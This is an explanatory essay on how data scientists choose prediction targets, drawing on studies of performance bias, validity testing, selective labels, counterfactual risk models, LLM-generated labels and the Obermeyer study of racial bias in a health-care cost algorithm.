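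Each participant played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the goal was to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it was to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring. Participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey answers as the target or join two with "or", which gave 10 + 45 = 55 possible targets. For the mental health task, the answers ranged from frequently worrying about mental health to frequently buying groceries online. Whenever a participant picked a target, the computer trained a model and reported its sensitivity, or true positive rate.

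The researchers chose answers so that the more relevant ones were harder to predict. For the academic task, they did this by renaming the columns of the mental health data. We can therefore learn from the experiment how people behave when relevance and performance conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur in real projects.

To score relevance, they used a language model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, or vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If d is the vector for the target's description and c the vector for the goal, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

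relevance = (d · c) / (|d| |c|).

The score was checked against the judgments of four students, who chose which of two targets was more relevant. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On mental health, the score agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other (0.44 and 0.45). On academic performance, it agreed with them better than they agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.49).

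The tool had four versions, and each participant used two, so 24 people tried each version. One only let participants build and test their own targets. Another also ranked all 55 targets by relevance, and a third ranked them by sensitivity. The last showed both measures and listed first the Pareto front (the targets that no other target could beat on one measure without doing worse on the other).

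The table gives the differences between the targets that participants finally chose, in standard deviations (a statistic called Hedges' g).

| Versions compared | Relevance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by sensitivity, against both measures | 1.34 lower | 1.13 higher |
| Ranked by sensitivity, against ranked by relevance | 1.33 lower | 0.84 higher |
| No ranking, against both measures | 1.16 lower | 0.84 higher |
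| No ranking, against ranked by relevance | 1.14 lower | higher, size not reported |

Guo and colleagues define performance bias as a tendency to favor targets that a model predicts well, even when they fit the goal poorly. Even participants who received no recommendations from the tool showed this bias. They started with highly relevant targets and moved towards more predictable ones as they saw the results.

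Participants did not seem to notice. Whichever version they used, they described their final choice as moderately relevant and said they had given the two considerations similar weight. One participant, using the sensitivity ranking, saw that some other targets had higher figures, reconsidered them and decided that "there's a reason that this could be relevant". This is only one remark, but it closely fits the two-way claim, because the performance figure affected what the participant considered relevant to the goal.

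When the tool displayed relevance scores alongside sensitivity, participants still looked for high sensitivity but mostly kept to targets that scored above 0.45 for relevance. They looked at 8.5 targets on average, compared with 14.8 when the tool gave no ranking. They also took 286 seconds instead of 402, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098). Of the 24 people who used this version, 18 preferred it to the other one they tried.

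These results are somewhat circular because the researchers measured relevance with the same score that two versions of the tool displayed. They therefore recalculated relevance from participants' own judgments of which targets were more relevant. The sensitivity ranking still led to less relevant choices than the version with both measures, by 0.84 standard deviations (p = 0.018). The tool with no ranking also led to less relevant choices than the version with both measures, by 0.75 standard deviations, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). The evidence that quick feedback by itself draws people away from the goal is therefore weaker than the evidence that ranking targets by performance does.

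"Bias" may also be the wrong word, because the tasks had no correct answer and a slightly less relevant target may be more useful if a model can predict it. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would like twelve hours' warning, but a reliable prediction three or six hours ahead may help them more. That argument is weaker for this experiment, because sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every student would score 100%. Participants also reported much the same priorities whichever tool they used, so a deliberate preference for performance does not explain why their choices differed.

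### Automated tools and coding assistants

Automated modeling tools and coding assistants let a data scientist try many targets in the time one used to take. If Guo and colleagues are right, such tools should display each target's estimated relevance next to its performance and warn when relevance is too low. A score based on wording would probably flag online grocery shopping as a poor proxy for mental health. It would be less useful for a plausible proxy such as arrests for crime, because the two words are close in meaning and comparing them would not reveal uneven policing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss causal relationships that an expert would notice.

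A coding assistant can also argue for a particular choice. Experts who hand their work to an AI agent usually assume that they still decide what to measure, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomized trial that asked 50 analysts to evaluate a program with a coding agent's help. The analysts made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent favored. One decision was whether to measure a farm's success by its yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

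In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) found that the analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 92% of the time when choosing an outcome measure. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts were not making mistakes. But 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their decisions, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Someone who later asked these analysts why they had chosen an outcome would mostly hear the agent's reasons without knowing it.

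Zhang and Coston studied what language models do when nobody tells them exactly what to predict. They focused on cases where past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. Suppose a child-welfare hotline receives calls about 100 families. It investigates 80 of the families and provides services, and 8 of these are reported again. Of the 20 it does not investigate, 10 are reported again. A model trained on all the records would estimate the risk of another report at 18%. But hotline staff need to know the risk if they do nothing, which is 50% if the two groups of families are alike. One remedy is to train the model only on families that the hotline did not investigate.

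Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for problems of this kind. The six models tested in August 2026 never solved the child-welfare problem or a similar one in health care when given only a general description of the task and the data. Five newer models, tested in September, solved the child-welfare problem in 23% of their responses and the health care problem in 2%. They solved a job-training problem in 78% of their responses, perhaps because it used a dataset that is famous in research on this issue. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the difficulty in the explanation but did not address it in the code.

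But when the prompt briefly described how the decisions affected outcomes, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses across the three problems. Somebody still had to know that the description mattered and include it, much as the analyst on the celiac project had to ask why some patients had test results. Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models could choose well between proxies, which is harder because there is no standard correction to apply.

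### Planning or improvising

Measurement theorists in the social sciences recommend defining a concept before collecting data on it. A researcher interested in mathematical ability should first define it, then design a test, and only then collect scores. That way, a shortage of data cannot change the definition unnoticed. Jake Hofman and colleagues have proposed a similar practice for machine learning, called preregistration, in which a team fixes its formulation of the problem before training any models. This would rule out the drift that Guo and colleagues observed.

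Guerdan and colleagues reply that most teams cannot collect data specifically for their project. As the analyst on the celiac project said, "you can't create data that don't exist". They also think that preregistration would prevent useful discoveries. The essay-scoring team, for example, learned that its borrowed measure was unsuitable only when it saw a model that never gave a six. Guerdan and colleagues would rather help people improvise well, with tools for comparing outcomes and guides for judging whether someone else's target suits a new setting. They compare this to city planning and software development, where flexible methods have often done better than rigid plans. That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether flexible methods also work better for choosing prediction targets.

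Their reply is more convincing when the data really are out of reach. CarCorp might have paid its dealers to cooperate, while the tutoring company had a good reason not to impose more tests on children. But even the tutoring company's head of data science said that if a "magical oracle" had offered the team any data it wanted, the team would simply have collected test results. For this participant, at least, improvising was a substitute for planned measurement.

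The two sides are also closer than they appear. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, so that validity cannot decline a little with every revision. To set a minimum for validity, a team needs some account of what it is trying to capture, and this is the measurement theorists' main demand. The team could write that account first, change the target as often as the data require, and check each new target against the account. The two sides still disagree about whether a team may change its target after seeing how well a model performs.

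The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug makes a more basic criticism, that machine-learning researchers recast problems of measurement as problems of prediction. Researchers who use satellite images or phone records to "predict poverty" in a region, for instance, are predicting the value of a particular poverty index, and they judge the model by how closely it matches that index. In one study from Rwanda, the index came from eight questions in a phone survey, including whether people owned a radio or a bicycle. The researchers' task, as they had defined it, did not include checking whether the index was a good measure of poverty. Mussgnug adds that when the model and the index disagree, the model may sometimes be closer to the truth, but researchers who treat the index as the right answer will count this as an error. In *AI Operationalism*, he argues that naivety alone does not explain why researchers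 equate a concept with its measure.

Guerdan and colleagues agree with part of this. Many of their participants' tasks were really measurements, such as scoring how "authentic" a student's writing was, and participants relied heavily on predictive performance to judge them. But participants also thought about validity, usually without using the term. The essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain the marks. Another participant checked whether a disease was as common in the records as expected, and a third tested in a field study whether a model that picked out relevant medical records saved doctors time.

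This rebuttal has limits. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, required some training or experience in the field, and asked participants directly how they knew their target was right. People recruited and questioned this way are more likely than most to describe such checks. Mussgnug's examples come from published papers, whose authors may have had doubts they left out. Data scientists may therefore worry about validity while they work but publish little beyond how well the model predicted its target.

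## Testing whether the recorded outcome stands for the goal

A team that doubts its target variable can go beyond the informal checks Guerdan and colleagues heard about in their interviews. Psychologists, political scientists and education researchers have long measured constructs that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology, and have developed tests of whether a measurement captures what it should. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapted these tests for machine learning. They argue that many of the harms discussed in algorithmic fairness research result from a mismatch between a construct and how people measure it.

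A school district that wants to hire effective teachers could train a model on its current teachers' "value-added" scores and use it to rank applicants. These scores estimate how much a teacher raises students' test results. Many American districts already have them, and they look like a suitable target, but *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists a hiring study based on such scores among its documented cases of a faulty target variable.

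### From the construct to the record

Before looking at its data, the district writes down what it means by an effective teacher. A construct like this can mean many things at first, and turning it into an explicit definition is called *systematization*, the subject of *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025). Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future. The district might ask the oracle how much more students would learn in a year with this applicant than with an average teacher. The district then compares the outcomes in its files with the oracle's answer and asks for which people the two are most likely to differ.

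Next, the team describes how the record comes about. In EVAAS, a widely used scoring system, students take standardized tests each year, and a statistical model explains each result roughly as

test score = average score + sum of (share of teaching time × teacher's effect) + error.

The average is for the state or district, and the sum covers the student's current and earlier teachers. EVAAS treats every teacher as average until the evidence suggests otherwise.

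Describing the process can expose faults that are invisible in the data. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period starting when the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, even though every payment in the file was correct.

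The team also lists what else could affect the recorded outcome. Private tutoring, a flu outbreak in test week or coaching for the test can change a class's results without changing the quality of the teaching. In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, the team imagines a model that predicts the *recorded* outcome perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. A model that predicted value-added scores perfectly would still favor applicants who are good at coaching for tests.

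### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives much the same result when the thing being measured hasn't changed. Critics say that many value-added scores fail this test. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and his teaching can hardly have changed that much. If chance errors cause such swings, averaging scores over several years will reduce them. But averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs every year, so a reliable score can still be a poor measure of effectiveness.

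*Face validity* means that the results look plausible, so a swing of 90 points rules it out. It is a weak requirement, and Coston, Kawakami and colleagues compare it to a statistical test that can reject a measure but never establish that the measure is valid.

*Content validity* means that the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts. People may disagree about what the construct means (contestedness), so the district has to state which meaning it has chosen. The measure should include everything relevant and only what is relevant (substantive validity), but test results leave out, for example, whether students come to enjoy reading. The formula should also have the right form (structural validity). EVAAS adds up teachers' effects, but a good teacher may achieve more with students who also had a good teacher the year before.

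*Convergent validity* means that the score agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure has different weaknesses, since two scores computed from the same tests would agree closely and share the same faults.

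*Discriminant validity* means that the score does not follow other constructs more closely than it should. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more students who were non-white, poor, learning English or in special education. Jacobs and Wallach think the scores are far more likely to reflect social inequalities than a tendency of more effective teachers to avoid those schools. A district could check this by following teachers who change schools. If their scores usually fall when they move to a poorer school, the score probably depends partly on the school.

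*Predictive validity* means that the score helps predict related outcomes that were not used to calculate it, such as whether a teacher's students later finish school. It differs from predictive performance, because a model could forecast value-added scores accurately even if the scores were unrelated to anything else of interest. *Hypothesis validity* means that the scores support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct, for instance that most teachers improve over their first few years. These two kinds of validity overlap, and some traditions treat them as one.

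*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the score. Districts have fired teachers over low scores, and teachers have narrowed their lessons to what the tests cover. Jacobs and Wallach count such effects as part of validity because a measure shapes how people understand the construct. This is close to the claim that data and questions shape each other. If a district hires and fires teachers based on test gains for long enough, "a good teacher" may come to mean one who produces those gains.

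Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as a matter of degree, so none of these tests has a pass mark, and the district has to judge how much evidence its purpose requires. A score too erratic to justify firing someone might be good enough for deciding whom to offer extra training. The pattern across schools is stronger evidence against value-added scores than the examples of Clifford and Wysocki. Those are individual cases from Cathy O'Neil's critical book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, so they don't show how common such errors are.

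Fairlearn, a popular software package for measuring fairness, explains all seven kinds of validity in its user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*. But the package's formulas for comparing groups still treat the recorded label as the true one.

### When records miss more of one group

Suppose a city wants to find people who need support. There are two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group need support. The city's records list 180 of them in group a and 120 in group b, with no false entries. A model learns to reproduce the records perfectly.

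| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 200 | 200 |
| People in need on record, all flagged by the model | 180 | 120 |
| True positive rate, tested on the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, tested on the records | 0% | 0% |
| Share of real need that the model finds | 90% | 60% |
| People in need whom the model misses | 20 | 80 |

The model makes no errors in either group when tested on the records, but it actually misses four times as many people in group b as in group a. A city that compared selection rates would notice a gap, 18% in group a against 12% in group b, but the gap would seem justified because the records show less need in group b.

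The general relationship is

recorded rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where s is the share of real cases that the records capture, and f is the share of people without the need whom the records wrongly include. In the example f is zero, so the recorded rates are 0.9 × 20% = 18% and 0.6 × 20% = 12%. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use a version of this formula to correct models trained on faulty records. If s is larger than f, and both are known, we can also work backwards:

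true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f).

More data of the same kind make the estimate of the recorded rate more precise, but they do not show how far that rate is from the true one. For a recorded rate of 12%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 0.2 with 100,000. With either sample, the true rate could be 12% if the records are complete, 15% if they capture 80% of cases, or 20% if they capture 60%.

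Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain when averaging works. The average of many ruler readings approaches a person's true height if the errors cancel out. On dating sites, both men and women exaggerate their height, and men do so more. Averaging more profiles would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too high.

A model can copy the records perfectly only in the extreme case where the features also reflect whatever kept 80 people in group b out of the records. Suppose instead that chance alone determines which people in need are recorded, at a rate of 90% in group a and 60% in group b. The features then do not distinguish recorded need from unrecorded need, so the model flags both at the same rate. But its scores are too low, and by different amounts if the features reveal the group. Someone with a 50% chance of being in need gets a score of 0.45 in group a and 0.30 in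 group b, so a cut-off of 0.4 selects the person in group a and rejects the one in group b. The damage therefore depends on both how many people the records miss and which ones, and the records contain neither fact.

### Outcomes seen only for people selected in the past

In the city example, the records were incomplete but the city's decisions played no part. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues draw a causal diagram that adds past decisions, and information that only the human decision-maker sees. When a decision cannot affect the outcome, as when someone guesses the number of jellybeans in a jar, measurement error is the only problem on their list that arises. When it can, they add four more:

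- selective labels, where the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome;
- intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome;
- selection bias, where past decisions favored some kinds of people;
- confounding, where unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome.

In 66 of 72 reviewed experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help, the researchers assumed that the target was accurate, that people and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

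Selective labels are common. The school district has value-added scores only for people it hired. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses another example, in which nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias. The celiac project had this problem because only patients who already seemed ill had test results. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in child welfare, student placement, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

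Suppose a bank lends to 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 20 of those borrowers default. The default rate is 5% among borrowers, but among all applicants it could be anything from 2% to 62%, depending on how many of the other 600 would have defaulted. If loan officers turned people down because of warning signs in an interview, the 600 are probably riskier than their files suggest. If the officers were prejudiced, the 600 may be as safe as the borrowers, or safer.

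Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied this problem with 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which led to a loan. Because they could not know who among the rest would have defaulted, they simulated lending decisions and outcomes for everyone, based on patterns in the real data. They then hid from the models the outcomes of applicants who received no simulated loan. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and others. It also made several models look more accurate than they were.

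Models ranked applicants better when the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with estimates from funded applicants with similar files. This method assumes that, among applicants with identical files, the bank's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. The simulation satisfied the first assumption because the researchers generated both decisions and outcomes from the files. A real bank's officers may have known more than the files contain. In that case the data may support only a range of answers, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes.

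The second assumption fails if every officer turns down a certain kind of applicant, because there are then no outcomes for such people and reweighting the other cases cannot supply them. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) proposed using the experts' agreement in such cases, in effect treating their shared decision as the label. That is reasonable if experts who agree are usually right, but it would preserve any prejudice they share.

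Comparing decision-makers can also recover some of the missing outcomes, because a lenient loan officer may have lent to someone much like a person whom a strict officer refused. This requires applicants to reach officers more or less at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong".

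A fairness test can be misleading if it covers only the people in the data, even when the model treats them alike. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues cite an analysis of New York police stops by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, in which equal error rates among the people police had stopped were compatible with significant differences among all the city's residents.

### Outcomes that the intervention changes

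Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine teachers who use a model to decide which students need a tutor. Tutoring always works, but it clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys have attended. Suppose that 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail without help, and that 20 of those 30 boys had a tutor. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without help flags 30 boys and 30 girls. But the 20 tutored boys passed, so they count as false positives. The false positive rate is therefore 22% for boys (20 of the 90 who passed) and zero for girls. Judged by these figures, the model seems unfair to boys, although it is right about every student.

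Coston, Mishler and colleagues therefore define error rates by what would have happened without the intervention. They tested this on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained a standard model on all the calls to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months, and a counterfactual model only on calls that staff had not investigated. If staff investigated half of all calls, the standard model would miss nearly 50% of the cases in which the county later removed a child from home, while the counterfactual model would miss 27%. Zhang and Coston later looked for the same remedy, training only on cases without the intervention, in language models' code.

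The usual fairness check was also misleading. It made the counterfactual model look poorly calibrated by race, because Black families were more likely to receive an intervention that lowered the risk of another report.

These results depend on three assumptions: that investigating one family does not affect another's outcome, that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of family had some chance of avoiding investigation. Nobody can test the second assumption, but the researchers consider it plausible because the records contain most of the information hotline staff used in their decisions.

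Removal from home is a serious outcome, but the county sees it only in cases it investigates. Another report can follow any call, so using it as the outcome avoids this problem of selective labels. But according to Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, poorer families and families of color are more likely to be reported again at the same level of actual risk. The counterfactual model predicts these reports, so it inherits that bias.

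An intervention can also change how accurately people record an outcome. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues give the example of a patient outside a care program whose heart attack goes undiagnosed. The formula for the recorded rate then needs separate values of s and f for people with and without the intervention. In their experiments, models that corrected for only measurement error or only intervention effects remained seriously unreliable.

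### Working without the true outcome

A small, careful measurement can supply information that is missing from a large file. The city in the earlier example could interview a random 200 of the 880 people in group b who have no record. If 18 of them are in need, the city can estimate that about 79 of the 880 are, give or take 35. This assumes that the sample is random, that people in need are as willing to take part as anyone else, and that the interviews identify need correctly.

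If interviews are too expensive, comparing several imperfect records can help show how many people each one misses. Suppose a second source lists 100 of the people in need in group b, and 60 of them are also among the 120 in the original records. The original records then include 60% of those 100, which implies a total of 120 / 0.6 = 200 people in need. This calculation assumes that, among people in need, being in one source does not make anyone more or less likely to be in the other. If both sources depend on visits to the same clinic, the overlap might be 80, and the same calculation would give only 150.

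Two statistical methods, latent class analysis and the Hui–Walter framework, extend this idea to records with false entries. Latent class analysis relies on the same kind of independence. The Hui–Walter framework, in its usual form, also assumes that each record is equally accurate in the populations being compared, which is what is in doubt here.

A simpler check is to train a model on one outcome and test it on others, which Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. In Allegheny County, a model that predicted removal from home also gave higher scores to children who later went to hospital with injuries. The check assumes that the two outcomes do not share a bias, so hospital records are better evidence than another outcome from the child-welfare agency's own files.

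Analysts can also calculate how much hidden error in the records it would take to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* for models that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. In the city example, suppose a model finds 75% of recorded need in both groups. In group b, it flags 150 people, including 90 of the 120 on record. If another 40 people in group b are in need but not on record, the model may have flagged all of them or none, so it finds between 90/160 = 56% and 130/160 = 81% of the group's real need. Even if group a's records are complete, so that its figure stays at 75%, we cannot say which group the model serves better.

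Such bounds need no assumption about which people the records miss, but the analyst has to assume a limit on how many they miss and, in this simple version, that the records contain no false entries. Fogliato and colleagues found that even small biases in the records can call the results of a fairness test into question.

### Labels written by language models

Language models have weakened one reason for teams to choose convenient targets, because the target no longer has to be a column that somebody has already filled in. The school district could write an instruction, such as "mark each lesson in which the teacher checks that students have understood", and have a model label thousands of lesson transcripts. Small teams can now start by defining what they want to measure, as measurement theorists recommend.

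But a language model can only label what the material contains. CarCorp could not have used one to find out which applicants a dealer had approved, and the district has no transcripts of lessons by people it never hired. Selective labels and intervention effects therefore remain problems. A team can also easily keep rewording its written instruction until the labels become easy to predict, and drift from its goal much as the students did in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

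According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), nobody now seriously disputes that language models can label text at scale, but it is still unclear what the labels measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge the quality of text. Reliability is the easiest part to check and easy to mistake for validity. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), for example, the researchers had a model label patterns of distorted thinking five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs.

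Repeating the same instruction and filtering the labels works well for removing occasional errors. If each run has a 10% chance of giving a particular wrong label, independently of the others, that label will pass the filter about once in 2,000 cases. But if the model misunderstands the instruction and gives the wrong label 90% of the time, that label will pass in 92% of cases. Repetition also doesn't test whether a slightly different wording would have produced different labels.

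Systematic errors do the most harm when they line up with the pattern that researchers want to study. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online conversations, labels from language models made it look as though addressing someone as "you" led to escalation. Checking agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem, and correcting for the models' measured error rates did not fix it, probably because the formula for recorded rates uses a single s and a single f, which cannot correct errors that depend on what a comment contains. The same error could also make a moderation system unfair if one group of users addresses others directly more often than another.

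The study recommends having people label a sample chosen to cover the pattern in question and basing the conclusions on their labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a way to do this cheaply. A language model labels every case, its labels help decide which cases people check, and those checks correct the estimated average. Unlike with ordinary confidence intervals, the statistical guarantee holds even if the auditors look at the results as they go and stop when they like.

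This method, though, estimates the average of the human labels. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues point out that these labels can vary substantially with the raters, the context and the instructions. A team that wants to label toxic comments therefore still has to decide whose judgment of toxicity it wants to capture, and recruit raters accordingly.

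## How the choice of outcome produced racial bias in a health-care algorithm

Outsiders who study a commercial model usually cannot compare its target variable with a better measure, because they have neither the labels nor other information about the people it scores. But for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked with a large American academic hospital and obtained a model's scores, the insurance data used to produce them, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified the model as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals.

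### From benefit to need to cost

The hospital used the scores to choose patients for high-risk care management, a program for people with complex health problems. Nurses coordinate the patients' care and patients get extra primary care appointments. The program is expensive, so health systems want to give the places to those who would benefit most.

A patient's benefit from the program is the difference between how they would fare with it and without it, and nobody can observe both. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. But the data don't record future health needs either, so the developer trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. As at CarCorp, this created a chain of proxies, in which spending stood in for need and need stood in for benefit.

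Cost was a natural choice because insurers' claims data record it well and in the same unit for everyone, while health has many dimensions and no single measure. Sicker people also tend to cost more. The hospital had a reason to care about spending too, because its contracts with insurers made it bear part of the financial risk. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers do want to find expensive patients, to reduce costs. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models of this kind, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

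Obermeyer and colleagues studied the finished algorithm and did not observe the developer's discussions. Their study is therefore much stronger evidence about the effects of a problem formulation than about how the available data led the developer to choose it.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, about 71% of them through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people. The model scored each patient from the previous year's claims, which listed diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The model did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically identified patients as candidates for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctors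 and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The model was fair by the usual test because its score was well calibrated for its target, cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but their average health differed.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
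| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the enrollment threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Earlier research that Obermeyer and colleagues cite implies that the difference in blood sugar control alone would lead to a 30% difference in death rates.

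Black patients in the sample cost more overall, averaging $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

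Poorer patients more often go without care because they lack time off work, child care or a ride to the clinic, which insurance does not pay for. Distrust and discrimination also contribute. In a randomized trial, Black patients were more willing to accept recommended preventive care from a Black doctor than from a White one. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so a developer could have anticipated the problem from published work.

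A simple calculation shows why an accurate prediction of cost has to be biased on health under these conditions. Suppose that average cost rises by b dollars with every chronic condition, and that Black patients cost g dollars less than White patients who are equally ill. If h is the number of conditions and a is the cost of a White patient with none, then

cost for White patients = a + b × h,

cost for Black patients = a + b × h − g.

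A correct cost score is the same for two people whose expected costs are the same. Setting the two costs equal gives

h for Black patients − h for White patients = g / b.

Care for Black patients costs $1,800 less than care for equally sick White patients. If each additional condition added $3,000 in costs, an invented figure, Black patients would have 0.6 more conditions than White patients at every score. More accurate cost predictions cannot reduce that difference. Removing race from the features does not eliminate it either, because a patient's past spending already reflects the obstacles to care.

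### Retraining the model on other outcomes

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same procedure, again excluded race, and differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

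| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The group's share of all spending fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, a significant drawback for a hospital whose main aim is to find expensive patients. But care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and the group's share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%.

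One way to measure label-choice bias is to have two models with different targets select the same number of patients, then compare a group's share of each selection. In this experiment, the difference is 26.7 − 14.1 = 12.6 percentage points. To judge which target is fairer, someone must also say what the score is for. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) recommends writing down the ideal target first, choosing the best available measures of it, and plotting their averages against the score separately for each group. If the lines for two groups differ, people in those groups with the same score have different average needs.

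The 2019 study's better-known and larger figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not from retraining. The researchers started with the patients the original model placed above the 97th percentile. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair were equally ill.

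A hospital could not expect a new model to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' recorded conditions, which a model would have to predict in advance. The simulation also never admitted sicker White patients from below the threshold. The 46.5% therefore indicates how large the disparity was at the threshold, while the 26.7% is a better guide to what a different target could achieve.

If the number of places is fixed, retraining the model cannot benefit every patient. When the Black share of the group rises from 14.1% to 26.7%, some White patients lose places they would have had. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they write in their *Playbook* that retrained models "just work better, for everyone". The argument for the change is that the patients who gain places are sicker than those who lose them.

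Changing the target also takes work. According to a commentary in *Science*, excerpted by Ethical Psychology (2019), the researchers went well beyond the developers by extracting and cleaning health records to measure how severe patients' conditions were.

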